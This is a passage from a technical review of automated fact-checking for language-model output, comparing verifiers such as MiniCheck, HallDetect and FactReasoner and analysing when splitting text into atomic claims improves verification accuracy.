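Most of these verifiers are large models, but Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, tested a much smaller one, with 770 million parameters. Their benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, combines ten existing datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. Models wrote most of the claims, and the documents include news, interviews, Wikipedia passages and web pages.

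The training data had to teach the small model to check every part of a claim. GPT-3.5 split a human-written claim into facts, and GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact that supported it only together. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all these sentences. Leaving out one sentence gave a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim. A second method started from human-written documents and removed their sentences one at a time. The two methods produced 14,000 examples in total, and Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

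The tests measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims that a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A verifier that guessed at random would score 50% on average.

| Verifier | Balanced accuracy | Cost of checking the 13,000 test items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $165 |
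| AlignScore, an earlier small verifier | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6% | $4.75 |

The small model matched GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost, without first splitting sentences into claims. It had learned far fewer facts than GPT-4, but the document supplied the facts, so it only had to compare two texts. A verifier can therefore be much weaker than the subject model if it has the right document.

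However, the benchmark always supplies the document, so it doesn't test whether a verifier could have found it. GPT-4 also helped build the training examples, so the small model depended on a stronger one. The large models in the table are several generations old, and newer ones may outperform a verifier this small.

A verifier that scores 75% also raises many false alarms. If it were right about 75% of supported claims and 75% of unsupported ones, it would flag 30 of the 100 claims in the first example, and only a quarter of the flagged claims would actually be unsupported. Scores varied widely between datasets. The highest was nearly 89%, on the reasoning steps that Jacovi and colleagues labelled, but no system scored above 60% on ExpertQA, whose questions come from specialists. Because every system scored so low on ExpertQA, some of its labels may also be wrong.

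HallDetect, the system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, uses an even smaller entailment model, with 435 million parameters. It cuts the source document into pieces of five different sizes, 31 pieces in all, and compares each claim with every piece. For a claim $a$ and pieces $k$, the score is

$$s(a) = \max_k P(k \text{ supports } a) - \max_k P(k \text{ contradicts } a)$$

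If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the whole response. That suits an audit where one false statement matters, but it exposes the system to the problem with long texts described above. A correct claim also has 31 chances of being wrongly contradicted. On three of four benchmarks, HallDetect did better than methods with similar hardware requirements, but the labels covered whole responses, so they don't measure its accuracy on individual claims.

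### One call for the whole response

Checking claims one at a time is slow. The method of Song and colleagues needs about 60 calls for a 14-sentence response: 14 to extract claims, 23 to search for evidence and 23 to judge the claims. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama to extract and judge claims in one pass. Their system searches for evidence on each sentence of the response and pools the results, and the model then lists every claim with its verdict.

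The reported speedup is 6.6 times. The average times imply a speedup of about 4.5 times, from 104 seconds per response to 23, perhaps because the 6.6 figure is an average of the speedups for individual responses. The search cost falls from about 1.7 cents per response to 1.1.

The new model's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with those of the older method, which also produced the training labels, so the correlation doesn't measure agreement with people. The new model reproduced 66% of the older method's claims with the same verdict, gave 18% a different verdict and missed 15%.

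The first author reviewed the model's verdicts on 401 claims from 21 responses and judged 8.5% of the verdicts wrong. In 76% of those cases, the model had accepted an unsupported claim, which means about 26 missed errors and 8 false alarms. The older method had labelled 41% of claims in this test set unsupported. If the share was similar among the 401 claims, the model caught about 85% of the unsupported ones, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%.

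Those rates are close to the 80% and 5% in the opening example, but they probably make the verifier look more accurate than it is. The reviewer had helped build the system and could see its labels while judging the claims. The review also compared each verdict with the evidence the model had received, so a verdict counted as correct if it followed from a misleading search result. Finally, the catch rate covers only the claims the model extracted, and the model missed at least one claim in 29% of the responses.

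For comparison, Rajendhran and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a more capable general model, the same combined task with three worked examples. Its scores correlated at only 0.33 with the older method's, and it extracted no claims in about 29% of cases. Training for the task evidently mattered more here than general ability.

### Weighing passages against each other

Most verifiers rely on the model to resolve disagreements between passages. *FactReasoner* instead uses a language model to estimate how likely each passage is to support or contradict a claim, then calculates a single probability from these estimates.

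Suppose one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. The system starts from even odds. If both passages are certainly reliable, the odds that the claim is true are

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = \frac{4}{9}$$

which is a probability of 31%. The system allows a 1% chance that each passage is false, which raises the result to 32%. If a third passage contradicts the second, the second counts for less. In the worked example in *FactReasoner*, this raises the probability to 59%, and the verdict changes to "supported".

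The probabilistic system reached an F1 of 0.83 against the human labels on 157 of ChatGPT's biographies, with Llama 3.1 70B making all the judgements. The prompt of Min and colleagues reached 0.73 with the same model. This F1 seems to treat supported claims as the positives, whereas the F1 scores in the earlier self-check experiments treated errors as the positives. Since 62% of the claims were supported, a verifier that accepted every claim would score about 0.77, which is better than the prompt and moderately worse than the probabilistic system.

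The probability model may account for little of the gain. A version that compared each claim only with the three passages retrieved for it scored 0.71. Comparing each claim with every passage retrieved for the biography raised the score to 0.83, and adding the relations between passages made no further difference. The experiment didn't include a plain prompt with all the passages, which would have separated the effect of the extra passages from that of the probability model.

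The extra reading greatly increases the number of model calls. A biography with 31 claims and three passages per claim has up to 93 passages, so the system may need nearly 2,900 calls, compared with 31 for a prompted verifier.

Extra passages can also make verification less accurate. Comparing each claim with all the passages raised the average number of claims per biography that a small entailment model judged contradicted from 5 to 16, and F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.53. Llama found an average of only 2 contradicted claims per biography. Each additional passage gives an unreliable verifier another chance to raise a false alarm, and HallDetect's 31 pieces create the same risk.

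### Missing and misleading evidence

A verifier that judges every passage correctly can still be wrong about a claim if the search returns the wrong pages. *FactReasoner* checked the claims in a set of answers to history questions against both Wikipedia and Google results. With Llama as the verifier, the system found support for 45% of the claims when it used Wikipedia and 76% when it used Google results. The claims had no human labels, so we don't know whether either figure is right. But if most of the claims supported only by Google results are true, the Wikipedia version raised false alarms on a large share of the claims.

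How a verifier treats missing evidence matters as much as the source it uses. With the same Llama model, claims and Wikipedia passages, different methods classed from 21% to 69% of the claims as supported. Presumably the lenient methods accept a claim when the passage is merely on the right topic, and the strict ones reject any claim the passage doesn't state explicitly.

Searching for sentences instead of claims also changes which evidence is found. Rajendhran and colleagues found that only 17% of the pages returned by claim searches also came up in sentence searches. When their model wrongly accepted a claim, the passage often matched part of the claim or described a similar person or event from another time or place.

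One remedy is to train the verifier to search. In the method of He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, a model plans its check, runs up to three searches, and returns a verdict with the evidence it relied on. Reinforcement learning then rewards it according to

$$R = 2w \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{verdict correct}] + \frac{|E \cap G|}{|E \cup G|} + R_{\text{format}}$$

where $E$ is the evidence that the model cites, $G$ is the evidence in the benchmark's reference answer, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output follows the required layout. For verdicts of "support" or "refute", the weight $w$ is 1 if the model cites all the reference evidence, 0.5 if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise. A model that guesses correctly after checking one part of a claim therefore earns little.

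Training raised the accuracy of verdicts by up to 22 percentage points. However, He and colleagues had kept only the roughly 70% of examples for which GPT-4o gave exactly the right verdict and evidence. This filter removed many badly labelled claims, but also claims that are hard for a strong model, where a better verifier would be most useful. They also found that larger models were less likely to answer "not enough information", which is a problem in a verifier whose searches often fail.

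### Claims whose main part checks out

Verifiers sometimes accept false claims even when they have all the evidence they need. Suppose a trial report shows that a drug lowered blood pressure in every age group, but least in the oldest patients. A model writes that the drug lowered blood pressure, most of all in the oldest patients. A verifier that finds the overall fall in the report may accept the claim without comparing the age groups.

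Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, argue that standard benchmarks fail to expose verifiers that check only a claim's most prominent detail. The false claims in these benchmarks usually get that detail wrong, such as a number or the direction of a trend, so these verifiers still reject them.

To expose the shortcut, Liu and colleagues started from true claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. GPT-5-mini listed facts found directly in the evidence, then relationships that combined those facts, then conclusions that combined the relationships. It altered one relationship or conclusion, left the direct facts intact, and wrote a new claim. People then removed claims that were ambiguous or accidentally true, which left about 200 *compositionally infeasible* claims for each kind of evidence.

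| Model | Evidence | Accepts true claims | Rejects ordinary false claims | Rejects compositionally infeasible claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trials | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Tables | 75.5% | 93.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Charts | 55.9% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Trials | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tables | 75.0% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Charts | 52.6% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
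| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Trials | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Tables | 87.0% | 89.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Charts | 75.6% | 87.3% | 60.6% |

All eight proprietary models in the study did worse on the new claims for every kind of evidence, by 2.0 to 26.7 points, though the smallest drops are within sampling error for sets of this size.

The false alarms are at least as serious. GPT-5.4 rejected about 20% of true claims about trials and 44% of true claims about charts. If 10 of 100 claims about trials were false in the ordinary way, it would flag about 27 of the 100, and only 35% of those flags would be correct. These claims are much harder to verify than a birthplace or a date, so the rates don't apply to biographies, but they are more relevant to justifications that interpret evidence.

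Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models had overlooked the relevant facts. Listing the direct facts in the prompt did not consistently help. Adding the relationships helped somewhat, and adding the conclusions brought the models close to a perfect score on trials and tables. The models could evidently find the facts but often failed to combine them.

Stricter instructions made Gemini reject more compositionally infeasible claims, but also more true ones. Prompting it to list the parts of the claim first had the same effect. With strict prompts, Gemini's results moved close to Claude's, so how readily each model rejects claims may explain much of the difference between them. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on such examples also made it reject more claims, but didn't make it much better at telling true claims from infeasible ones.

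### Errors that models share

Different models often make the same mistakes, so a second model's opinion may not be independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

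Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because two good models that both give the correct answer would count as sharing an error. But the overlap was large even among weaker models.

Two models share an error only if both are wrong and both make the same mistake, so

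$$P(\text{shared error} \mid \text{subject wrong}) = P(\text{verifier wrong} \mid \text{subject wrong}) \times P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

Suppose the subject model gets 100 questions wrong, and the verifier, working from memory, gets 50 of the same questions wrong. If 60% of the verifier's wrong answers match the subject model's, the verifier will accept 30 of the 100 errors. If they matched at the chance rate of 33%, it would accept about 17.

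The overlap depends heavily on the pair. For four pairs of models answering difficult science questions, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports how often both models gave the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one was wrong. This share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. These figures aren't comparable with the 60%, which leaves out cases where only one model was wrong, but they suggest that the choice of second model can matter a great deal.

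Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user without the answer key couldn't tell which model that was.

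All of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where many models can pick the same tempting wrong option. Models writing freely have more ways to be wrong, so they may make the same mistake less often. But a verifier can accept a mistake that it wouldn't have made itself. Davidson and colleagues found that models from different companies often accept the same false statements, so the problem also occurs outside multiple-choice tests.

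### When no stronger model exists

If the subject model is the most capable one available, any other model that checks it from memory is a weaker judge. Kim and colleagues simulated this by grading models against another model's answers instead of the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted errors it shared, and underrated more accurate models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it got wrong.

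Suppose the subject model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge gets 90 of those 95 right and nothing else. The judge wrongly rejects the 5 correct answers that it got wrong itself. Both models are wrong on the remaining 5 questions. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the judge accepts 3 of those errors and flags 2. It therefore raises 7 flags, of which only 2 are real errors. Replacing the subject model's answers with the judge's would lower accuracy from 95% to 90%.

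Checking claims against documents doesn't depend on a stronger model. In the MiniCheck experiment, a small model could compare a claim with a text because the text contained the information the model lacked. The method of making training data might also work without a stronger model. When researchers remove a sentence from a document, they know roughly what the label should be, so they depend less on the generator's judgement of whether the claim is true. The subject model could perhaps create examples for its own verifier, but GPT-4 also checked many of the labels in MiniCheck's data, and a subject model checking labels could pass on its own mistakes.

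A verifier's reliability as an oracle therefore depends on the claim. If a good source states a fact outright, such as a birthplace, a modest model that reads the source can probably check it. If the evidence doesn't settle the claim, or a reader has to combine several findings, even current models miss errors and reject many true claims. A strong subject model probably makes fewer mistakes about facts that sources state outright, so its remaining errors may be the ones that verifiers handle worst.

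Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error rates of each pairing of subject and judge against known answers. For a document-based verifier, about 460 correct claims with independent labels are enough to estimate a 5% false-alarm rate to within two percentage points. Labelling them would cost between $46 and $69 at the 10 to 15 cents per claim that Min and colleagues paid. Measuring the catch rate also requires false claims, which are harder to collect when the subject model makes few mistakes. If only 1 claim in 100 is false, someone would have to label about 10,000 claims to find 100 false ones.

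## Experiments on whether splitting helps, and how finely to split

Most of the verifiers in these tests judged one small claim at a time, but a verifier can also give a single verdict on a whole sentence. A few experiments vary only the splitting, keeping the verifier and the text the same, and their results are mixed.

*MiniCheck* gives an example where splitting should help. In an interview, one speaker expects some airlines to say that weather and labour problems are beyond their control. Another says he understands about the weather, but that labour is within the airlines' control. A model's summary reports that airlines blame both factors and that experts disagree. Splitting the summary gives four claims: airlines blame the weather, airlines blame labour, experts disagree about the weather, and experts disagree about labour. Only the claim that experts disagree about the weather is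 wrong. A verifier that reads the whole summary may find the disagreement in the interview and accept everything. If it gets the weather claim separately, it has only one claim to check, and its verdict also shows where the error is.

The main argument against splitting is that every extra claim is another chance for a false alarm. A split sentence normally passes only if all its parts pass. Suppose a sentence has $n$ parts, and the verifier flags a share $f$ of correct parts and a share $c$ of false ones. If its verdicts are independent,

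$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{all parts correct}) = (1-f)^n$$

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{one part false}) = 1 - (1-c)(1-f)^{n-1}$$

A hypothetical verifier that reads four-part sentences whole, wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones and catches 80% of those with an error has a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. If it had the same two rates on single parts, it would accept only 81% of correct sentences and reject 83% of faulty ones, for a balanced accuracy of 82%. Some of the faulty sentences would be rejected only because the verifier flagged a correct part. To match the original balanced accuracy, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 3% and a catch rate of about 85% on single parts. Splitting therefore has to make each check noticeably easier before it improves the overall verdict. It also takes more model calls, and the model that does the splitting may lose or distort some of the content.

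### The same verifiers with and without splitting

*MiniCheck* tested GPT-4 and seven smaller verifiers on whole sentences, then on the same sentences split into atomic claims, typically two to four per sentence. One of the ten datasets already consisted of atomic claims, so it was not split.

| Verifier | Balanced accuracy, whole | Balanced accuracy, split | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 75.6% | +0.3 |
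| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 74.7% | 73.3% | −1.4 |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa version | 72.7% | 73.2% | +0.5 |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa version | 72.6% | 72.7% | +0.1 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 71.5% | +1.1 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9% | 69.1% | +1.2 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | 64.6% | −1.9 |
| SummaC-CV | 62.1% | 58.8% | −3.3 |

Splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but raised the cost of the test from $107 to $212. The researchers report that splitting increases time and cost by a factor of two to four, depending on the dataset, and advise against it until it clearly improves accuracy.

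The largest MiniCheck model may have lost accuracy because its training had already taught it to check every part of a sentence, so splitting added little except more chances for false alarms. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Hu, Long and Wang in which splitting helped weak verifiers more than strong ones. The *MiniCheck* results don't fit that pattern well, since the weakest verifier lost the most.

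This test leaves out two of the main reasons for splitting. The verifier always received the right document, so splitting couldn't improve the search for evidence. In a system that has to search, a query about one fact may find a page that a query about the whole sentence misses, and the researchers say splitting may still be necessary for that purpose. The test also scored whole sentences, so locating the error within a sentence didn't improve the score.

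### When each part has its own evidence

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, argue that results conflict because studies pair claims with evidence in different ways. They collected 399 rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events, keeping only those complex enough to contain several facts. GPT-3.5 split the rumours into 1,169 sub-claims, which the researchers reviewed by hand. Three annotators labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences that justified the label in news articles from within two days of the event.

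The researchers dropped the 31% of rumours whose overall status was "unverified", which left about 274. They asked Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, whether each remaining rumour was true. Each F1 score below is the average of the scores for true and false rumours.

| What the model received with the rumour | Gold labels for the sub-claims | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All the evidence, without sub-claims | No | 0.564 |
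| Sub-claims, with all the evidence repeated after each | Yes | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims, each with its own evidence | Yes | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims, with all the evidence repeated after each | No | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims, each with its own evidence | No | 0.549 |

The best result scored 0.06 higher than the whole-rumour check, but it depended on two things a working system wouldn't have: evidence that people had picked out for each sub-claim, and their verdicts, which were included in the prompt and reveal much of the answer. Without the verdicts, the same evidence scored slightly below the whole-rumour check. Repeating all the evidence made no reliable difference, with or without the verdicts.

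Akhter and colleagues also replaced the gold labels with labels predicted by a model. When Qwen predicted them, F1 was 0.596 with separate evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. When a graph neural network trained on the task predicted them, the scores were 0.584 and 0.442. A coin toss would score about 0.48 on this mix of true and false rumours, so combining repeated evidence with unreliable labels gave worse results than chance.

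The two higher scores exceed the 0.564 for whole rumours, but they are weak evidence that splitting helps. They still relied on hand-picked evidence, and they appear to come from the test portion of the data, which has only about 55 true or false rumours. The predicted labels were also poor. Qwen found 31% of the false sub-claims, and only 28% of the sub-claims it called false were false. The graph network found 4% of the false sub-claims but often answered "unverified". Akhter and colleagues conclude that abstaining does less harm than giving a wrong verdict. This is plausible, but the network's F1 with separate evidence had a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs, which is too large to support a comparison with Qwen.

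Gold labels for every sub-claim raised F1 only to 0.627, which is surprisingly low. If a rumour's verdict depended only on its sub-claims, a model that knew the status of each one should do much better. The reason may be a mismatch between the labels, since the verdicts on whole rumours came from an older dataset, whereas the new annotators judged sub-claims using early news reports and left 34% of them unverified.

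The researchers repeated the comparison on two other datasets that had neither gold labels nor separate evidence for sub-claims. On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, which covers several subject areas, splitting lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On 163 claims from COVID-Fact, F1 fell from 0.737 to 0.725, a difference within the noise. The MMM-Fact claims averaged only two sub-claims each, so there was little to gain from splitting them.

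In all these runs, Qwen received the sub-claims together in one prompt and gave one verdict. The experiment therefore tests whether listing the parts helps a model judge the whole claim, not whether it helps to send each part to a verifier separately. It also covers only one model, because the other two the researchers tried couldn't handle the structured input.

### Matching the size of the claim to the verifier

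A system that splits text also has to decide how far to go. Lu and colleagues measure the size of a claim as

$$\text{atomicity} = \log_2(\text{number of facts})$$

so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0, and a claim with four has atomicity 2. To get claims of different sizes, they merged the human-written atomic facts from the biography study in pairs, up to 16 facts at a time. They also cut single facts into fragments. For example, the statement that *The String* is a collection of poetry became "String exists" and "String is a collection".

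They then measured several small verifiers' confidence in their verdicts as the gap between the probabilities of "True" and "False". With retrieved passages, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was most confident about single facts, while a T5 model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims containing four facts. Always splitting claims into single facts would therefore suit the Llama model but not the T5 model.

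Lu and colleagues therefore trained a small network to decide repeatedly whether to split a claim in two. The reward was an increase in the verifier's confidence, so training needed no gold labels. On claims with two or four facts, the verifier's confidence was on average 0.07 higher than with four fixed ways of splitting. Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points on PerplexityAI's claims. But on ChatGPT's claims, accuracy was lower than with any of the four fixed methods in five of six comparisons. The worst result was 51%, on four-fact claims with no evidence, where the fixed methods reached 80% to 83.5%. The verifier's confidence in that case was still higher than with any fixed method.

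Lu and colleagues attribute this to a weak verifier and to ChatGPT's claims being harder to check. Another possible explanation is how often each method rejects claims. On claims with four facts, several fixed methods had exactly the same accuracy, 83.5% for ChatGPT and 39.2% for PerplexityAI, as they would if they rejected every claim. Rejecting every claim gives high accuracy only when most claims contain an error. A network that splits less would reject fewer claims, so it would do better on PerplexityAI's claims and worse on ChatGPT's. The verifier's confidence was also an unreliable guide to its accuracy.

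*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* describes a decomposer that learns from labelled sentences instead. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first imitates splits by a model fifty times its size. It then goes through reinforcement learning with a reward for correct layout, for claims that another model rates as well formed, and for helping the verifier reach the right verdict. The reward for the verdict is

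$$r = 1 - (\bar{p} - \ell)^2$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the geometric mean of the verifier's probabilities that the sub-claims are supported, and $\ell$ is 1 if the whole sentence is supported and 0 if not. Suppose a sentence contains an error. If the verifier gives the unsplit sentence a probability of 0.6, the reward is 0.64. If the decomposer separates the error and the verifier gives the two parts 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.3 and the reward rises to 0.91.

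| Way of splitting | Average number of sub-claims | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt of Min and colleagues | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| Prompt of Song and colleagues | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| The researchers' own prompt, without training | 7.8 | 69.2 |
| The trained decomposer | 8.1 | 71.8 |
| The network of Lu and colleagues, with a different verifier | 1.7 | 65.9 |

These averages combine single sentences with long responses. For short PerplexityAI inputs built from two facts, Min and colleagues' prompt produced about 11 pieces, while the trained decomposer produced 2.4. Human reviewers found that the pieces from the prompt overlapped heavily and that some were trivial, stating only that a date is a date. Very fine splitting therefore requires more checks and seems to add noise.

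The result for very coarse splitting is harder to interpret because that test used a different verifier, but it does suggest that errors can go unnoticed in large pieces. On long answers from Microsoft Copilot, verdicts using the network of Lu and colleagues were correct for 94% of supported responses but only 8% of unsupported ones, compared with 61% and 50% for the trained decomposer. A search based on a long passage that mixes true and false claims probably returns pages about the true claims, which make up most of the passage.

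The main comparison doesn't include checking claims without splitting them, so it can rank ways of splitting but can't show that splitting is worthwhile. The reward's contents also matter. When the researchers skipped the imitation stage and rewarded the decomposer only for layout and the verifier's verdicts, it split less. It did better on the biography claims it had trained on, but its F1 on questions about world knowledge fell from 68.6 before training to 64.9.

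### Splitting below the atomic claim

In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, Cattan, Roit and colleagues use even smaller units. They turn a sentence into question-and-answer pairs, each linking one action or event to a single detail, such as who did it, when or why.

In an example from Cattan and colleagues, a news article reports that a man with measles has died, that an examination couldn't establish whether measles was the main cause, and that an inquest will open on Tuesday. A model's summary says that the inquest is already open, that the man died of measles, and that the examination didn't show how he caught it. "The man died of measles" would normally count as an atomic claim, but Cattan and colleagues split it into two question-answer pairs. The article supports the first, "Who died? A man", but not the second, which gives measles as the cause. For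 27% of the actions and events in their data, the source supported some pairs but not others.

As with the Curie sentence, finer splitting raises the measles summary's score. The usual method split it into five claims, of which the article supported one, for a score of 20%. Cattan and colleagues list twelve pairs, of which seven pass, for a score of 58%. The summary is equally misleading either way, but the smaller units include more facts that are hard to get wrong, such as that a man died. The pairs help to find the wrong words, but they require twelve checks for one sentence.

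### Isolating a fact and adding context

Splitting can strip a claim of its context, and rewriting the claim to restore that context (decontextualisation) can add too much. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) illustrates both problems with a sentence that calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors of 1930s cinema. Splitting gives "He was a director". A rewriter may turn this into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which is false even though Tarantino is a director.

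To solve this, the researchers give the verifier both versions. It judges only the short claim and uses the long one to identify what the claim is about. They compared this with simpler methods on biographies written by 12 language models, using the same 7-billion-parameter verifier throughout.

| What the verifier judged | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|
| Short claims without added context | 33.0% |
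| Claims split first, then rewritten with context | 46.0% |
| Sentences rewritten with context first, then split | 44.6% |
| Short claims, with their rewritten versions as context | 46.4% |
| Claims from rewritten sentences, with those sentences as context | 61.5% |

The same biographies therefore scored from 33% to 61.5%, a range so wide that comparing two language models would mean little unless both scores came from the same procedure. Repeated claims explain only a small part of the range. When the procedure adds context before splitting, several sentences may each yield the claim that Tarantino is a filmmaker, and every copy counts. Removing duplicates lowered the highest score only from 61.5% to 59.2%.

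Wanner and colleagues also found that adding context to the claims changed about 19% of individual verdicts, mostly from unsupported to supported. Nearly half of the changes in that direction involved replacing a pronoun, but the verifier's prompt already named the person the biography was about, so a stronger model might have needed less help with pronouns. In one of their convincing examples, a rewriter gave a Mexican wrestler the real name of a different wrestler, and the verifier then rejected the true claim that he had begun a wrestling career. It accepted the claim when the prompt included both the original and rewritten versions. But the researchers had no human labels to compare the verdicts with, so the experiment measures how much the verdicts changed, not whether they became more accurate.

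*MiniCheck* did have human labels, and it found no benefit from adding context to the claims. GPT-4 rewrote between 11% and 57% of them, depending on the dataset. Its accuracy as a verifier stayed at 75.3% while the cost rose by half, and none of the smaller verifiers improved. Each claim came with a relevant document, which probably made it clear who a pronoun like "he" referred to. The researchers expect added context to matter more when a search engine has to find the document using only the claim.

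### Measuring the quality of extracted claims

Metropolitansky and Larson assess extraction separately from verification, using 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. They first check whether each claim follows from the text. To measure coverage, they have a model break each sentence into elements, mark each one as verifiable or not, and look for it among the extracted claims. They don't score atomicity, partly because earlier experiments had found no consistent benefit from smaller claims.

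Their test for missing context compares the verdict on each claim with the verdict on a version that a model rewrites to include as much context as possible. The system searches for evidence on each version. A claim passes if both versions get the same verdict and, where that verdict is "supported", the evidence for the original also supports the rewritten version. A few claims also pass because only the original led to evidence that supports both versions.

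| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable elements included | Unverifiable elements left out | Good outcome on the context test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| Method of Song and colleagues | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE, an earlier system | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| Combined splitting and rewriting prompt of Wanner and colleagues | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

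The method of Song and colleagues is good at excluding opinions and advice, but it also omits 44% of the verifiable elements, so the verifier can't catch errors in those. The combined prompt of Wanner and colleagues includes nearly everything, but about one in nine of the resulting claims doesn't follow from the text. If the verifier rejects one of these claims, the subject model may be marked wrong for an error the extractor introduced.

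Claimify's advantage on context is small. About a fifth of its claims still fail, including 11.5% for which the short and full versions get different verdicts. Claimify puts the context it infers in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a verifier or reader can see which words the extractor added.

GPT-4o extracted the claims and also did most of the grading. Metropolitansky and Larson checked samples by hand and agreed with 97% of the coverage labels. They didn't measure the accuracy of the final verdicts, so the table can't show whether better extraction improves fact-checking.

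### True parts that make a false whole

Claims can be accurate, complete and clear and still lose the connection between two facts. Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in chemistry and later shared the one in physics. Separate claims about the two prizes would pass because she did win both, even though the order is wrong. The claims would also pass if the model wrote that she received the 1911 prize because she had already shared the 1903 one, even though that reason is invented.

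A dropped qualifier can have the same effect. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss a sentence describing Stephen Miller, an adviser to Donald Trump, as "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies". An extractor might shorten this to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search could then find a John Miller who designs buildings, and the claim would pass on evidence about the wrong man. The shortened claim would pass even if the original sentence had named a policy that Stephen Miller had nothing to do with.

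In the clearest test of this problem, by Zheng, Lapata and Pan, claim-by-claim checking did no better than guessing on stories retold in a misleading order. Reading each text whole worked better. A model that reads the whole text has access to the relationships between facts, but it can still miss errors in them. The models that Liu and colleagues tested saw complete claims and still accepted many in which only a relationship between facts was wrong.

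Splitting can also turn a true sentence into false claims. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". This could mean that both companies made progress in both fields, or that Company A worked on energy and Company B on agriculture. If the second reading is right, an extractor that lists all four combinations creates two false claims. Claimify sets unclear sentences aside to prevent this.

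One remedy is to make the connection a separate claim. The decomposer in *Distill and Align* must identify relations such as cause, time order, comparison and negation before writing any claims. For the Curie sentence, it should produce a claim that the chemistry prize came first, which a verifier can reject. The question-and-answer pairs of Cattan and colleagues similarly express relations through "when" and "why" questions, so smaller units don't have to lose them.

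Both methods mainly help within a sentence. The decomposer works on one sentence at a time, with only the two sentences before it and the two after it as context, so a story that rearranges events across several paragraphs would probably still pass.

### When splitting pays

Splitting is easiest to justify when someone needs to know which words are wrong, because a verdict on a whole sentence doesn't identify them. It is also likely to help when the evidence for a sentence's facts is in different places, provided the system can find the right evidence for each fact. If the verifier already has a short document that covers the whole sentence, the *MiniCheck* results suggest that splitting will add computation but little accuracy.

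A system can also decide for each claim whether to split it. In *Think Right, Not More*, Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025) tested this on claims about numbers and dates. They recorded which claims a model judged correctly without splitting and which it got right only after breaking them into sub-questions. To predict whether a new claim needed splitting, they compared its hidden states with those of the two groups.

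Chungkham and colleagues' system uses the prediction to decide how much reasoning to do, not whether to split. Simple claims get one attempt, and complex ones get several, from which a trained model picks the best. This was 1.8 times as efficient as giving every claim several attempts, and they report an 18.8% improvement over a single attempt. The same prediction could in principle decide which claims to split. However, the "complex" group also includes claims that the model got wrong even after splitting, so splitting would not help some of them.

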